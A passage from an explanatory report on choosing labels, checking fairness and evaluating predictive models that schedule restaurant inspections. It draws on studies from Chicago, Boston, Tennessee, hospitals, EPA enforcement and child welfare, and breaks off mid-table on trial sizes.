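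Weights based on illness data could be quite different. In the Minnesota study by Appling and colleagues, unstocked sinks had a stronger link with *Salmonella* cases than inadequate hand-washing did. This may be because an inspector can see an empty soap dispenser at any time, but sees a worker skip washing only if it happens during the visit. An empty dispenser may therefore be better evidence of what staff do on other days, so the stronger link doesn't mean that soap matters more than washing.

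The simplest way to turn such results into weights is to take the natural logarithm of each odds ratio, which gives a violation with no link to illness a weight of zero.

| Violation | Odds ratio in Minnesota | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-washing sinks without soap or towels | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| Food-contact surfaces not clean | 2.3 | 0.83 |
| Cold food too warm | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Hot food too cool | 0.9 | −0.11 |
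| Raw food not kept apart from ready-to-eat food | 0.2 | −1.61 |

A restaurant with an unstocked sink and a warm refrigerator would score 1.25. One that kept raw chicken above the salad would score −1.61 and rank as safer than a restaurant with no violations. No department should use the negative weight, which probably reflects the design of the study. Adding the weights also counts the same problem twice if dirty surfaces and empty soap dispensers tend to occur together. A regression that includes all the violations would reduce this double counting.

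Combining the data with experts' estimates makes the weights more stable. Suppose experts think that hot food at the wrong temperature doubles the odds of illness, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 5.3 times the odds. Averaging their estimate with the Minnesota result on the log scale, with more influence for the more precise one, gives an odds ratio of about 1.2. This seems reasonable for a hazard that causes some outbreaks but had no clear link with sporadic *Salmonella*.

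For raw food, the same calculation gives 0.5, which would still reward restaurants for a dangerous practice. Averaging can't correct a biased study, so the department should set the weight to zero or higher and look for better data.

If the department predicts each common violation separately and applies the weights afterwards, it can change a weight in response to new evidence without retraining any model, and it can show a restaurant owner which hazard produced the score.

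Weights do not correct inspectors' errors. If one inspector cites unstocked sinks 16 times as often as another, a higher weight for sinks increases the difference between the scores of the restaurants they inspect. A department should therefore measure how often inspectors agree on the items with the highest weights before relying on those weights.

The options differ in which places they cover and how soon they reveal a problem, as well as in their errors and biases.

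| Label | Coverage | Delay | Main error | Known or likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded violations | Every place that inspectors visit | Months between visits | Hazards that a short visit misses | Restaurants with strict inspectors look worse |
| Complaints of illness | Places that somebody reports | Days after the meal | Customers blame the wrong meal | More complaints about Asian restaurants with the same inspection score |
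| Tweets | Customers who tweet publicly and share their location | Up to five days in nEmesis | Ambiguous messages and wrong locations | The system missed languages other than English |
| Online reviews | 61.3% of restaurants in the New York study | Depends on when customers write | Little information about workers' hygiene | Fewer reviews in some areas, and prejudice about cuisines |
| Searches and location | Google users who share their location | Incubation time, plus time for several searches | Chance clusters of searches | Probably favours areas with more smartphone users |
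| Breaches that precede pathogen findings | Meat and poultry plants, using results from those that FSIS tests | Selection uses the previous calendar year's data | Chance links and small comparison groups | Plants with more tests have more chances of a positive result |
| Reported injuries | Workplaces that must report them | Months or longer | Injuries that employers leave out | Honest employers look more dangerous |
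| Disease burden | Plants that make foods with a burden estimate | Depends on when experts update the estimates | National averages hide differences between plants | Experts' assumptions affect the ranking |
| Weighted violations | Same as recorded violations | Same, plus time to estimate the weights | Imprecise weights | Differences between inspectors remain |

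## Checking who gains and who loses from the label

Whichever label a department chooses, its model will send inspectors to some kitchens sooner than others. Owners face the visit, any fine and sometimes a closed kitchen, while diners gain if an inspector finds a hazard early. When a model wrongly puts a restaurant at the top of the list, the owner loses, the restaurant's customers may gain a little, and customers elsewhere wait longer for the places they eat to be inspected.

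In one re-analysis of Chicago's model, Kannan and colleagues objected on behalf of owners, who cannot choose their inspector. In the other, Singh and colleagues shared that concern but mainly examined which customers benefit.

### Two measures of a fair schedule

Research on fairness in machine learning usually deals with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. "Demographic parity" requires the same share of positive decisions in every group. "Equal opportunity" requires the same share among the people who deserve a positive decision. An inspection schedule produces dates instead, so Singh and colleagues replace the shares with average waiting times. If *T* is the number of days from the start of the period to the visit, a schedule is fair between districts A and B when

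equal time to inspection: average *T* in A = average *T* in B

equal time to detection: average *T* in A, cited places only = average *T* in B, cited places only

Time to inspection covers every owner on the list, while time to detection counts only visits that end in a critical citation. Singh and colleagues give time to detection more weight because it is closer to what diners care about.

A schedule can pass either test and fail the other. In this invented example, each district has 100 restaurants, and inspectors cite 20 of them.

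| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: average day of a visit | 30 | 30 |
| Schedule 1: average day of a citation | 15 | 30 |
| Schedule 2: average day of a visit | 25 | 35 |
| Schedule 2: average day of a citation | 20 | 20 |

Under Schedule 1, owners in both districts wait equally long, but inspectors find the northern violations 15 days sooner. Under Schedule 2, diners in both districts do equally well, but northern owners get their visits 10 days earlier. If the department runs out of time before the end of its list, most of the owners who avoid a visit will be southern.

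Neither measure covers penalties. In Chicago, a restaurant is about 16 times as likely to get a critical citation from an inspector in the purple group as from one in the brown group, regardless of when the visit takes place. Equal waiting times would not help an owner who is assigned an inspector from the purple group.

### Chicago's nine districts

Singh and colleagues divided Chicago's records into 19 periods of 60 days, dropped three incomplete ones and averaged the results over the other 16. They compared the city's nine districts, which residents call "sides".

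In the original order of visits, every district was close to the citywide average on both measures. Under the city's model, inspectors would have found violations sooner than average in four districts and later in five, including two where they would have been at least ten days later. In the city's own test, the model brought the citywide average forward by about a week. If it did the same here, diners in those two districts would have waited about three days longer than with no model.

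Time to inspection followed a similar pattern. The favoured districts therefore gained largely because all their inspections happened earlier, and less because the model identified their worst kitchens.

This is because inspectors work in limited areas. The table uses Singh and colleagues' counts of visits. Its last column shows the citation rate each district would have if every inspector group cited at its citywide rate, regardless of differences between the kitchens.

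| District | Visits | Share by purple and blue inspectors | Citation rate expected from the inspectors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,143 | 46% | 18% |
| Far North | 3,434 | 38% | 18% |
| South | 1,020 | 35% | 16% |
| Far Southeast | 716 | 22% | 16% |
| Central | 3,489 | 22% | 15% |
| Far Southwest | 973 | 18% | 11% |
| Southwest | 1,799 | 7% | 11% |
| West | 2,989 | 12% | 10% |
| Northwest | 1,256 | 5% | 9% |

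The North and Far North gained most from the model, and the four districts at the bottom of the table all lost. Purple inspectors made no visits in the Northwest or Southwest. Even if every kitchen in Chicago were equally clean, a model trained on these records would send inspectors to the North first.

### Race, income and price

Chicago is highly segregated, so Singh and colleagues expected the gaps between districts to produce gaps between racial groups. They looked up the racial make-up of the census area around each restaurant and used it to weight the delays. If an area is 60% white, a violation there counts as 0.6 of a violation for white residents.

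The model moved inspections forward in areas with more white and Black residents and back in mainly Hispanic areas. These differences were much smaller than those between districts, and Singh and colleagues treat the finding as essentially a null result. People with incomes over $90,000 gained most and those with incomes under $15,000 gained least, but the margins of error were too wide to support a conclusion. The model also seemed to favour the most expensive restaurants, though only 92 inspections were in that price class.

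Singh and colleagues doubt their own measurement because their districts may be too large or badly drawn to capture segregation, and because it relies on the assumptions that people eat near home and that all residents of an area use its restaurants equally. These assumptions seem particularly unrealistic in the city centre, where many diners are commuters or tourists.

Averages across a whole racial group can also hide large local differences. Suppose violations are detected five days early in a district that is 70% white and 30% Hispanic, and five days late in one with the opposite mix. If both districts have equally many violations, white residents gain two days on average and Hispanic residents lose two. The groups are then four days apart, while the districts are ten days apart. The small racial differences in Chicago therefore don't mean that delays are small in the districts where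 violations are found latest.

### Six attempts at a fairer schedule

Singh and colleagues tried four ways of retraining the model and two ways of using the existing one differently. Three of the retraining methods come from other researchers' work on fair classification.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the inspector groups | The new model never sees them | Smaller gaps between inspector groups, no clear improvement between districts |
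| Limit the correlation (Zafar and colleagues) | Training allows almost no covariance between the score and the inspector group | Large gains in the Far Southwest, Southwest, West and Northwest; the North and Far North fall slightly behind the average |
| Balance two halves (Rezaei and colleagues) | Training balances purple, blue and orange inspectors against green, yellow and brown | Less even between inspector groups than Zafar's method |
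| Protect every possible group (Krishnaswamy and colleagues) | A weighted mix of models serves each group in proportion to what its own best model could achieve | Similar to Zafar's method |
| Blank the groups when scoring | The city's model stays, with every inspector marker set to zero | Purple still comes first and brown last, by less |
| Rank within each group | The city's model stays, and each inspector group keeps its daily number of visits | Gaps between inspector groups become negligible, and the gap between the North and Northwest closes |

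Rezaei's method probably did worse because it accepts only two groups. It cannot stop the model from putting purple inspectors' restaurants ahead of orange ones, since both are in the same group.

To compare fairness with speed, Singh and colleagues measured unfairness as

*d* = |*μ*₁ − *μ*| + |*μ*₂ − *μ*| + … + |*μ*ₙ − *μ*|

where *μ* is the average day of detection for the whole schedule and *μ*₁ to *μ*ₙ are the averages for each group. If the overall average is day 25 and three districts average days 20, 26 and 33, then *d* is 5 + 1 + 8 = 14.

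The original order of visits was the fairest and slowest schedule, while the city's model produced the fastest and the least fair to the inspector groups. Between these extremes, a schedule is worth considering only if no other schedule, or mix of schedules, is both faster and fairer. Both changes in how the city uses its model met that standard or came close, for inspector groups and for districts. Some retrained models came close for inspector groups, but none did for districts.

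### Why changing the use of the model worked better

Retraining changes the predictions, but much of the unfairness arises later, when the department sorts them all into a single list. Singh and colleagues point out that the models learn to classify restaurants, while the city uses them to rank and schedule.

A small difference in scores can cause a large difference in inspection dates. Suppose restaurants' scores are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.18. If an input that correlates with strict inspectors raises one district's scores by 0.02, a restaurant there moves up by as much as a quarter of the list, or 15 days in a 60-day period. A fairness constraint can therefore make that input's effect on scores small and still leave a large difference in inspection dates.

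Ranking within each group avoids the problem because the department never compares a purple inspector's restaurants with a brown inspector's. Restaurants in a group share an inspector coefficient, which adds the same amount to their log odds and cannot change their order. The group also keeps its original visiting dates, so its average time to inspection does not change.

Blanking the inspector markers produces the same order within each group, for the same reason. But it then merges the groups into one list, where the other inputs can separate the groups again.

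Ranking within groups is slower than the city's single list, and it assumes that each inspector judges critical violations consistently from one visit to the next. It also does little for diners at restaurants whose inspector rarely cites anything, because the model has few positive labels from which to learn which of those kitchens are the worst. Singh and colleagues ask whether a department should choose which inspector visits each restaurant, as well as changing the dates.

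### Cuisine in Boston and Tennessee

A label can also divide restaurants by characteristics other than place. In early 2016, Glaeser and colleagues compared three ways of choosing restaurants for inspection in Boston. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, another combined violation history with Yelp data, and inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own areas.

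| Among each method's top 20 per area | Past violations only | Violations and Yelp data | Inspectors' own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve "ethnic cuisine" | 54% | 54% | 32% |
| Belong to a chain | 37% | 32% | 49% |
| Deliver | 53% | 61% | 41% |

Both algorithms chose restaurants with ethnic cuisines for inspection far more often than the inspectors would have. The change in actual visits was smaller because inspectors visited only about a third of the restaurants the algorithms chose, compared with 61% of those they chose themselves.

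The simpler algorithm had no data on cuisine, so its 54% must come from the inspection records. Either these restaurants had more hazards, or inspectors recorded more when they visited. The restaurants on the algorithms' lists had about 50% more weighted violations than those the inspectors chose, but inspectors recorded those violations too, so the result fits both explanations. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that managers need to deliberately build in fairness constraints, and report that some inspection departments are sensitive to this kind of targeting.

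In Tennessee, Jones and colleagues compared average scores across 19,700 inspections of 2,379 restaurants.

| Cuisine | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Indian | 74.8 |
| Japanese | 76.4 |
| Mexican | 77.4 |
| Chinese | 77.7 |
| Italian | 81.0 |
| Pizza | 82.3 |
| Barbecue | 82.9 |
| Thai | 83.1 |

They call these variations small. An average violation in Tennessee lowered a score by about 1.7 points, so the gap between Thai and Indian restaurants is roughly five violations per visit. That would be enough to change the order of a list. The gap is still much smaller than the 23 points between the strictest and most lenient inspectors, although the extremes of 190 inspectors will naturally be further apart than those of eight cuisines.

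The table is weak evidence about how safe each cuisine is. Jones and colleagues included only restaurants they happened to know, and they did not check whether the same inspectors visited each kind of restaurant. Most violations in Tennessee concerned floors, walls and equipment, so a low score may reflect an old building. Jones and colleagues also suggest that restaurants with a distinct cuisine are more often locally owned, without a chain's rules on design and hygiene. Prejudice against Asian food in general would not explain the pattern, since Thai restaurants had the highest scores.

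### Telling real risk from inspector bias

A first step is to compare cuisines within each inspector's own visits, which removes the effect of some inspectors being stricter overall. If the gap between Indian and pizza restaurants disappears, it came from which inspectors were assigned to which restaurants. If it remains, the kitchens may differ or the inspectors may share a prejudice, and more inspection records cannot show which.

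An experiment could test for a shared prejudice. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with ethnicity. A health department could give its inspectors two written accounts of a kitchen that differ only in the restaurant's name, "Luigi's" or "Taj Mahal", and compare the violations they cite. Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few features of a person, or a restaurant, are as easy to change as a name.

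To find out whether the kitchens differ, the department needs a measure that does not depend on its inspectors. It could take restaurants with the same risk score, swab their food-contact surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory without the restaurants' names. If 20% of pizza restaurants have contaminated surfaces but only 10% of Indian restaurants with the same score do, the score exaggerates the risk at Indian restaurants. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 200 restaurants of each kind. The swabs would not measure refrigerator temperatures, so the department would need loggers for those.

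Confirmed illnesses would be a better measure still, but a single city has too few of them. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers have their own prejudices about cuisine.

### A label swap in health care

Hospitals, unlike health departments, have a record of harm for everyone the model scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could therefore compare the scores of a model that predicted medical costs with patients' actual health. They studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one hospital, where a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for extra care.

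The model's unfairness appeared only when the researchers compared patients' health instead of their costs. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The model had passed the usual fairness test because Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the next year, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 at the middle of the range. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions.

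Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, which did not include race, and changed only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
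| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for help. The models differed much less in how well they predicted costs or health, so a hospital that compared only their accuracy could easily have missed this effect.

Accounts of this work often also quote a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Those figures come from a simulation, not from the new models. The researchers started with the original model's selection and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used patients' recorded health, whereas a real model has to predict health in advance.

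The company behind the original model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any special fairness method.

Doctors' judgement corrected much less of the bias than choosing patients by predicted health would have. Doctors could decide whether to enrol many of the patients, and 19.2% of those who entered the program were Black. Choosing patients at random from the same score bands would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. A health department should therefore not count on a manager's review to correct for a bad label.

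The choice of inputs also affects who benefits. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues left past costs and demographic details out of a model that predicted costs, the model found more high-need patients and selected more Black patients at every program size. When they included those inputs, it selected more high-spending patients, who were disproportionately white.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct connection to the risk. In Chicago's model, nearby burglaries and requests for garbage carts seem to be inputs of this kind. They may reflect the neighbourhood, and so the inspectors who work there, more than the kitchen. A department that can measure real hazards in even a small sample of restaurants could use those measurements to decide whether to keep such inputs, although the sample would be too small to train a model.

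### Which water polluters count

A label can also shift protection from some places to others even when every record is accurate. In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied models that could support a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drive to reduce Clean Water Act violations.

The EPA aimed to lower the rate of noncompliance, the share of facilities that break the rules. An alternative is to count the pollution that facilities discharge above their permitted limits. According to Stanford News (2021), researchers found that focusing on the rate rather than the excess pollution would move enforcement away from the most severe violators, which are more often in densely populated minority communities, and towards smaller facilities in rural, mostly white areas.

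Suppose a small rural plant exceeds its limit by 100 kilograms in each of three quarters, and a large urban plant exceeds its limit by 50,000 kilograms in one. The small plant breaks the rules three times as often, but the large one releases over 160 times as much excess pollution. A count of violations doesn't show how large they are, and neither does Chicago's yes-or-no label.

The choice of which facilities to include had a similar effect. The initiative at first left out facilities with general permits, which cover many similar sites under one set of terms. Such facilities make up about 40% of all wastewater treatment facilities, according to Stanford News. States differ in which facilities get general permits, and Benami and colleagues found that these arbitrary differences shifted protection away from areas with more minority residents. Adjusting the model could not have fixed this,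 because its data never included the excluded facilities.

### Fairness scores computed on a faulty label

The hospital study could expose an unfair model because it had data on health. Most agencies can calculate fairness only from the label, so an error in the label affects both the model and the fairness test.

Equal time to detection covers only the hazards that inspectors cite. Suppose two districts each have 100 kitchens with hazards. Inspectors cite 90 of them in the north and 8 in the south, on day 30 on average in both districts. The districts are equal on this measure, although it leaves out 92 hazards in the south and only 10 in the north. Unless the southern inspectors get staff to fix problems without writing them down, diners there are much worse off.

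Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, 2020) developed a way to calculate how much label error would overturn a finding about fairness. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The data show only who was arrested again, and police may be more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones. To keep the example simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that the arrest records are complete for Black defendants but miss some white defendants who reoffended.

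COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration on recorded arrests. Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest, and chance could easily explain the differences. But the tool would fail the test if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8, where the gap between the groups was already widest, had reoffended without being caught. When Fogliato and colleagues ruled out such an extreme concentration, 30 uncaught white reoffenders were enough. These are worst cases, so they show that the evidence for calibration is fragile without showing that COMPAS is unfair.

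Label error can also make a fair model look biased. In data from Pennsylvania, a similar tool seemed to overstate the risk of white offenders. (The paper gives the opposite direction in one place, but only an overstatement fits its calculation.) This apparent overstatement could disappear if the records had missed 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the true total. In that case, an agency that used the arrest data to "correct" the tool might introduce a bias.

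A health department can do the same calculation for its districts. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 visits in the north and 1,000 in the south to restaurants with a risk score of 0.15, and cite 150 in each district. The score looks perfectly calibrated. But if northern inspectors caught every hazard and southern inspectors missed 33, just 18% of the hazards there, the true rates would be 15% and 18.3%, and a standard test would detect the difference. Citation rates differ by far more than 18% between Chicago's inspector groups, so a fairness score based on their citations cannot show that the model is fair.

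If a department has no better label, it can at least test whether its model predicts something it should not. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) compares how well a score predicts an acceptable outcome with how well it predicts an unacceptable one, such as race. In a university admissions example, the score passed the test for gender but not for race.

For restaurants, the acceptable outcome could be a critical citation and the unacceptable one a visit from a purple or blue inspector. The department would recalibrate the scores separately for each outcome, so that a difference in how common they are does not distort the comparison, and then calculate the average prediction error for each. If the error is not clearly lower for citations, the scores may reflect the inspector more than the kitchen. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, but as a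 reason to re-examine the label. Passing this test would show only that the score predicts citations better than it predicts inspectors, and the citations could still be biased.

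## Evaluating the model on outcomes other than violations

Once a model is in use, the citation rate is the easiest figure to check. A rise can have several causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the model is succeeding. Suppose 20% of a city's kitchens have a hazard and inspectors record 70% of the hazards in the kitchens they visit, so 14% of visits end in a citation. After the model's launch, the rate rises to 18%. Any one of the changes in the table would be enough to raise the rate to 18%.

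| | Visited kitchens with a hazard | Hazards that inspectors record | All kitchens with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Better targeting | 26% | 70% | 20% |
| Stricter inspectors | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Worse kitchens | 26% | 70% | 26% |

The citation rate could have risen to 18% because the model targeted inspections better, because inspectors became stricter, or because kitchens got worse. Only better targeting would be to the model's credit. Stricter inspectors would have raised the rate without the model, and worse kitchens would mean that diners are less safe than before. A department that has only citation records cannot tell which of these caused the rise.

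If a department visits every restaurant, better targeting should hardly change the annual citation rate, because inspectors still see the same kitchens in a different order. Citations would rise early in the inspection cycle and fall later. The annual rate goes up only if the department cannot finish its list and the model changes which restaurants are left out.

### Chicago after January 2015

Kannan and colleagues compared Chicago's monthly citation rates before and after January 2015, using 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections of restaurants from 2010 to mid-2018. They could not measure how much sooner inspectors found violations once the city began using the model, because nobody knows when each restaurant would have been inspected without it.

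They reasoned that if routine inspectors caught problems sooner, customers would have less to complain about. The citation rate should then stay the same or rise on routine visits, and stay the same or fall on complaint visits. Both rates rose. On routine visits, inspectors cited more violations for food temperature, food storage, staff hygiene, toilets and hand-washing facilities, and fewer for cross-contamination.

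Kannan and colleagues suggest that the rise occurred because restaurant openings and closings had changed the mix of kitchens, or because better training had made inspectors stricter. When they showed the results to the health department, staff said that changes made after feedback from the state could explain it.

Complaint visits are a useful comparison because the model does not choose them. A rise in violations recorded on these visits suggests that something else changed, such as how strict inspectors were, and that change may have affected routine visits too. The model could still have helped by bringing some visits forward, even if inspectors also got stricter.

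The citation rate on complaint visits is also an imperfect test of prevention. Suppose 100 complaints would have led to 16 critical citations, but earlier routine visits prevent 50 of those complaints, including six that would have led to citations. The department then receives 50 complaints and issues 10 citations, so the rate rises from 16% to 20% even though customers run into fewer violations. Confirmed complaints per restaurant would be a better measure, if customers remain as willing to complain.

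The model may also make its own predictions come true. Chicago's inspectors don't see the risk scores, but Kannan and colleagues point out that an inspector may guess why a restaurant appears early on the schedule and look harder. They also warn against comparing programs by citation rate. FINDER, Google's search-based system, prompted only 132 visits, whereas routine inspectors have to visit every restaurant, including the clean ones.

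### Whether an earlier visit finds the same violation

The city's simulated gain of 7.4 days assumes that each visit would have had the same result on any other day of the test. Kannan and colleagues doubted this because temperature violations were more common in summer. To check whether a changing mix of restaurants explained the pattern, they examined 8,783 routine inspections of the 51 most common chains and adjusted for the chain. Inspectors still cited food temperature and food storage violations more often in warmer months.

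The benefit of an earlier inspection depends on how long a fault lasts. An undersized refrigerator stays until somebody replaces it, so an inspector who arrives a week sooner can spare diners a week of warm food. A tray of chicken left out one afternoon is gone the next day. An inspector who comes a week earlier might find a different tray, which the city's measure would count as a success even though the visit did nothing to shorten the hazard from the original tray. If only half of the violations in the test were lasting faults, the average gain in protection would be about 3.7 days instead of 7.4.

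Kannan and colleagues recommend studying the assumption with data the city does not publish. A direct test would need two unannounced observations of the same kitchens, about a week apart. The first observer could not mention ordinary faults to the staff, who would then fix them, but would have to step in if diners were in immediate danger.

### The Boston pilot

Boston avoided the before-and-after problem in 2016 by trying three ranking methods in the same weeks. Glaeser and colleagues describe four periods of about two weeks each between 1 February and 25 March. In each period, the head inspector asked every inspector to rank the restaurants in their ward. Two algorithms also ranked restaurants. One averaged past violations, and the other added Yelp data and used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The city merged the top restaurants from all three rankings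 into one randomly ordered list per inspector and called it a "new way of doing inspections".

The lists were too long, and inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on them, mostly choosing the ones they had ranked themselves. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues re-estimated the results in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), a draft that does not name the city. The scores use Boston's point scale, which runs from 1 for a building defect to 5 for a risk factor such as poor refrigeration.

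| | 2019 analysis | 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, inspectors' own ranking | 8.19 | 6.80 |
| Extra points, past violations only | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| Extra points, violations and Yelp data | 4.51 | 5.03 |
| Visited, of those the inspectors ranked in their top 20 | 61% | 58% |
| Visited, of those ranked by past violations | 32% | 29% |
| Visited, of those ranked with Yelp data | 31% | 27% |

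The figures differ mainly because some restaurants were on more than one method's list. The 2019 analysis counts such a restaurant once for each method, which raises the inspectors' average. The 2022 draft puts these restaurants in a separate group, which had the worst results, at about 14.5 points per restaurant.

The algorithms picked restaurants with about 50% more points in the 2019 analysis and over 70% more in the 2022 draft. Neither version showed a detectable difference between the two algorithms. The margin of error in the 2022 draft is about four points in either direction, so the Yelp data may have helped considerably or not at all.

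Inspectors did not visit 148 restaurants that only an algorithm had ranked highly, and made 171 visits to restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly. If the 148 were as bad as the algorithms' picks that inspectors did visit, visiting them instead would have added about 730 points to a total of roughly 2,600. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the unvisited restaurants could have been cleaner, as Glaeser and colleagues warn.

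The researchers also checked whether inspectors had good reasons to ignore the algorithms. Inspectors most often cited distance, but an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one they drove to next. They also did not clearly favour overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants. The city kept experimenting for a few years, then went back to scheduling by required visits and complaints.

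The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), also finds that the algorithms predicted violations better but inspectors' decisions did not improve. It adds interviews with 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose where to go. The 2022 draft covers 29 departments in more detail. Seven used some kind of data-driven ranking, and those that had tried sophisticated models had gone back to simpler ones. Most of the others thought they had too little data, although every department had its own inspection history. In one department that offered a ranking, 39% of inspectors never used it.

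Boston's result is encouraging for a department that wants to find violations, because a simple average of past violations did about as well as a much more complicated model. Differences in inspectors' strictness should also matter less than in Chicago, since each method ranked restaurants within a ward and most wards had a single inspector. But the city had told inspectors that it used data to add restaurants to their lists if they were likely to have violations. An inspector sent to an unfamiliar restaurant could guess why it was on the list and look harder, which Kannan and colleagues also feared could happen in Chicago.

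The pilot offers much less evidence about illness. Its researchers assume that inspections capture the true violations, and they did not measure whether anyone fell ill. Among restaurants that only one method ranked highly, the algorithms' picks averaged about 1.5 violations in the most serious class and the inspectors' picks 1.1, a gap that chance could explain. A department could therefore gain many points by finding more building defects without reaching many more of the kitchens most likely to make people ill.

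### Hospital records as an outside check

Kannan and colleagues repeat other researchers' warning that a government model should not predict an outcome that the agency itself controls. Citations and foster care placements are both such outcomes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores children reported for suspected abuse or neglect by their chance of later being placed in foster care. The score could predict placements accurately and still reflect only the habits of the officials who remove children.

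*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) checked the score against hospital records, which the agency does not write. The study matched 47,305 children reported between 2010 and 2016 to visits to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
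|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

High-scoring children might simply have used this hospital more, or been easier to match to its records. To test this, the researchers looked at cancer visits, which a child-welfare score should not predict, and found no association. But this result cannot rule out differences in how readily families seek care, because parents have much less choice about cancer treatment than about whether to take a child with a minor cut to hospital.

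A health department could do the same with its restaurant scores and past outbreaks. Suppose a city has 15,000 restaurants, and the half with the lowest risk scores cause about six reported outbreaks a year. Suppose also that the 5% with the highest scores cause three times as many outbreaks per restaurant, or 1.8 a year in total. Five years of records would give about an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the department could use existing records instead of waiting for new ones.

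Customer complaints about wrong bills could replace cancer visits. If high-scoring restaurants also get more of these complaints, they may just have more customers, or customers who complain more. A positive result would still show only that the score predicts outbreaks, not that inspections prevent them.

### Testing what else a score predicts

Coston's test formalizes the reasoning behind the cancer comparison by comparing a score's errors on acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. It can measure these errors with log loss, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that are wrong.

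Coston's main example is a model trained to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median. Its area under the curve was 0.63 for those grades but 0.89 for whether the student was white. When Coston compared the losses for race and three measures of academic success, race had the smallest loss for 91% of students. A version designed to hide race also failed Coston's test, as did the COMPAS score for defendants. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicts a new arrest better than it predicts being under 25, and the p-value for race was 0.0255, narrowly missing the 0.025 threshold.

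The law-school result looks worse than it is, because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about individual students could give everyone a 93% chance of being white, and its average log loss would be about 0.25. If it instead had to predict whether grades were above or below the median, its log loss would be 0.69. Coston recalibrates the scores partly to prevent such distortions, but recalibration cannot remove this one. The area under the curve, 0.89, is better evidence that the model had learned information about race, because it does not depend on how common an outcome is.

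In Chicago, the same problem would make the test too easy. About 14% of training visits ended in a critical citation, and purple or blue inspectors made 24% of the visits. A model that gave every restaurant the average chance would have a log loss of 0.41 for citations and 0.55 for the type of inspector, so it would pass. A fairer test would compare how much the score reduces each loss relative to that model. If the score cuts the loss by 5% for citations and 15% for the type of inspector, it predicts the type of inspector better than it predicts citations.

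### A trial with outbreaks as the outcome

None of these checks can show that using a model makes people safer, but a randomised trial can. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one in child welfare. Families in a Colorado county were randomly assigned to have their score shown to or hidden from the social workers deciding whether to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

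Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores workers could see than among those whose scores were hidden, although workers investigated about as many families in both groups. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), so the evidence for the overall effect is not strong. Workers did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score let workers concentrate on what was new in each report, a benefit that no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed.

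The trial could be this small because hospital visits were common, with 43% of the children making at least one. Restaurant outbreaks are far rarer. Tennessee's 49 outbreaks among about 13,000 restaurants over four years give

49 / (13,000 × 4) = 0.00094 outbreaks per restaurant per year

Suppose a trial compares restaurants on the usual schedule with restaurants on the model's schedule. The number of restaurant-years needed in each arm is approximately

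*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)²

where *λ*₁ is the outbreak rate on the usual schedule and *λ*₂ the rate on the model's. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A 20% fall, the size once claimed for the grade cards in Los Angeles, would lower the rate from 0.00094 to 0.00075. That requires about 375,000 restaurant-years per arm, with roughly 353 outbreaks in one and 283 in the other.

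| Fall in outbreaks | Restaurant-years per arm | Length of a trial with 13,000 restaurants |
|---|---|---|
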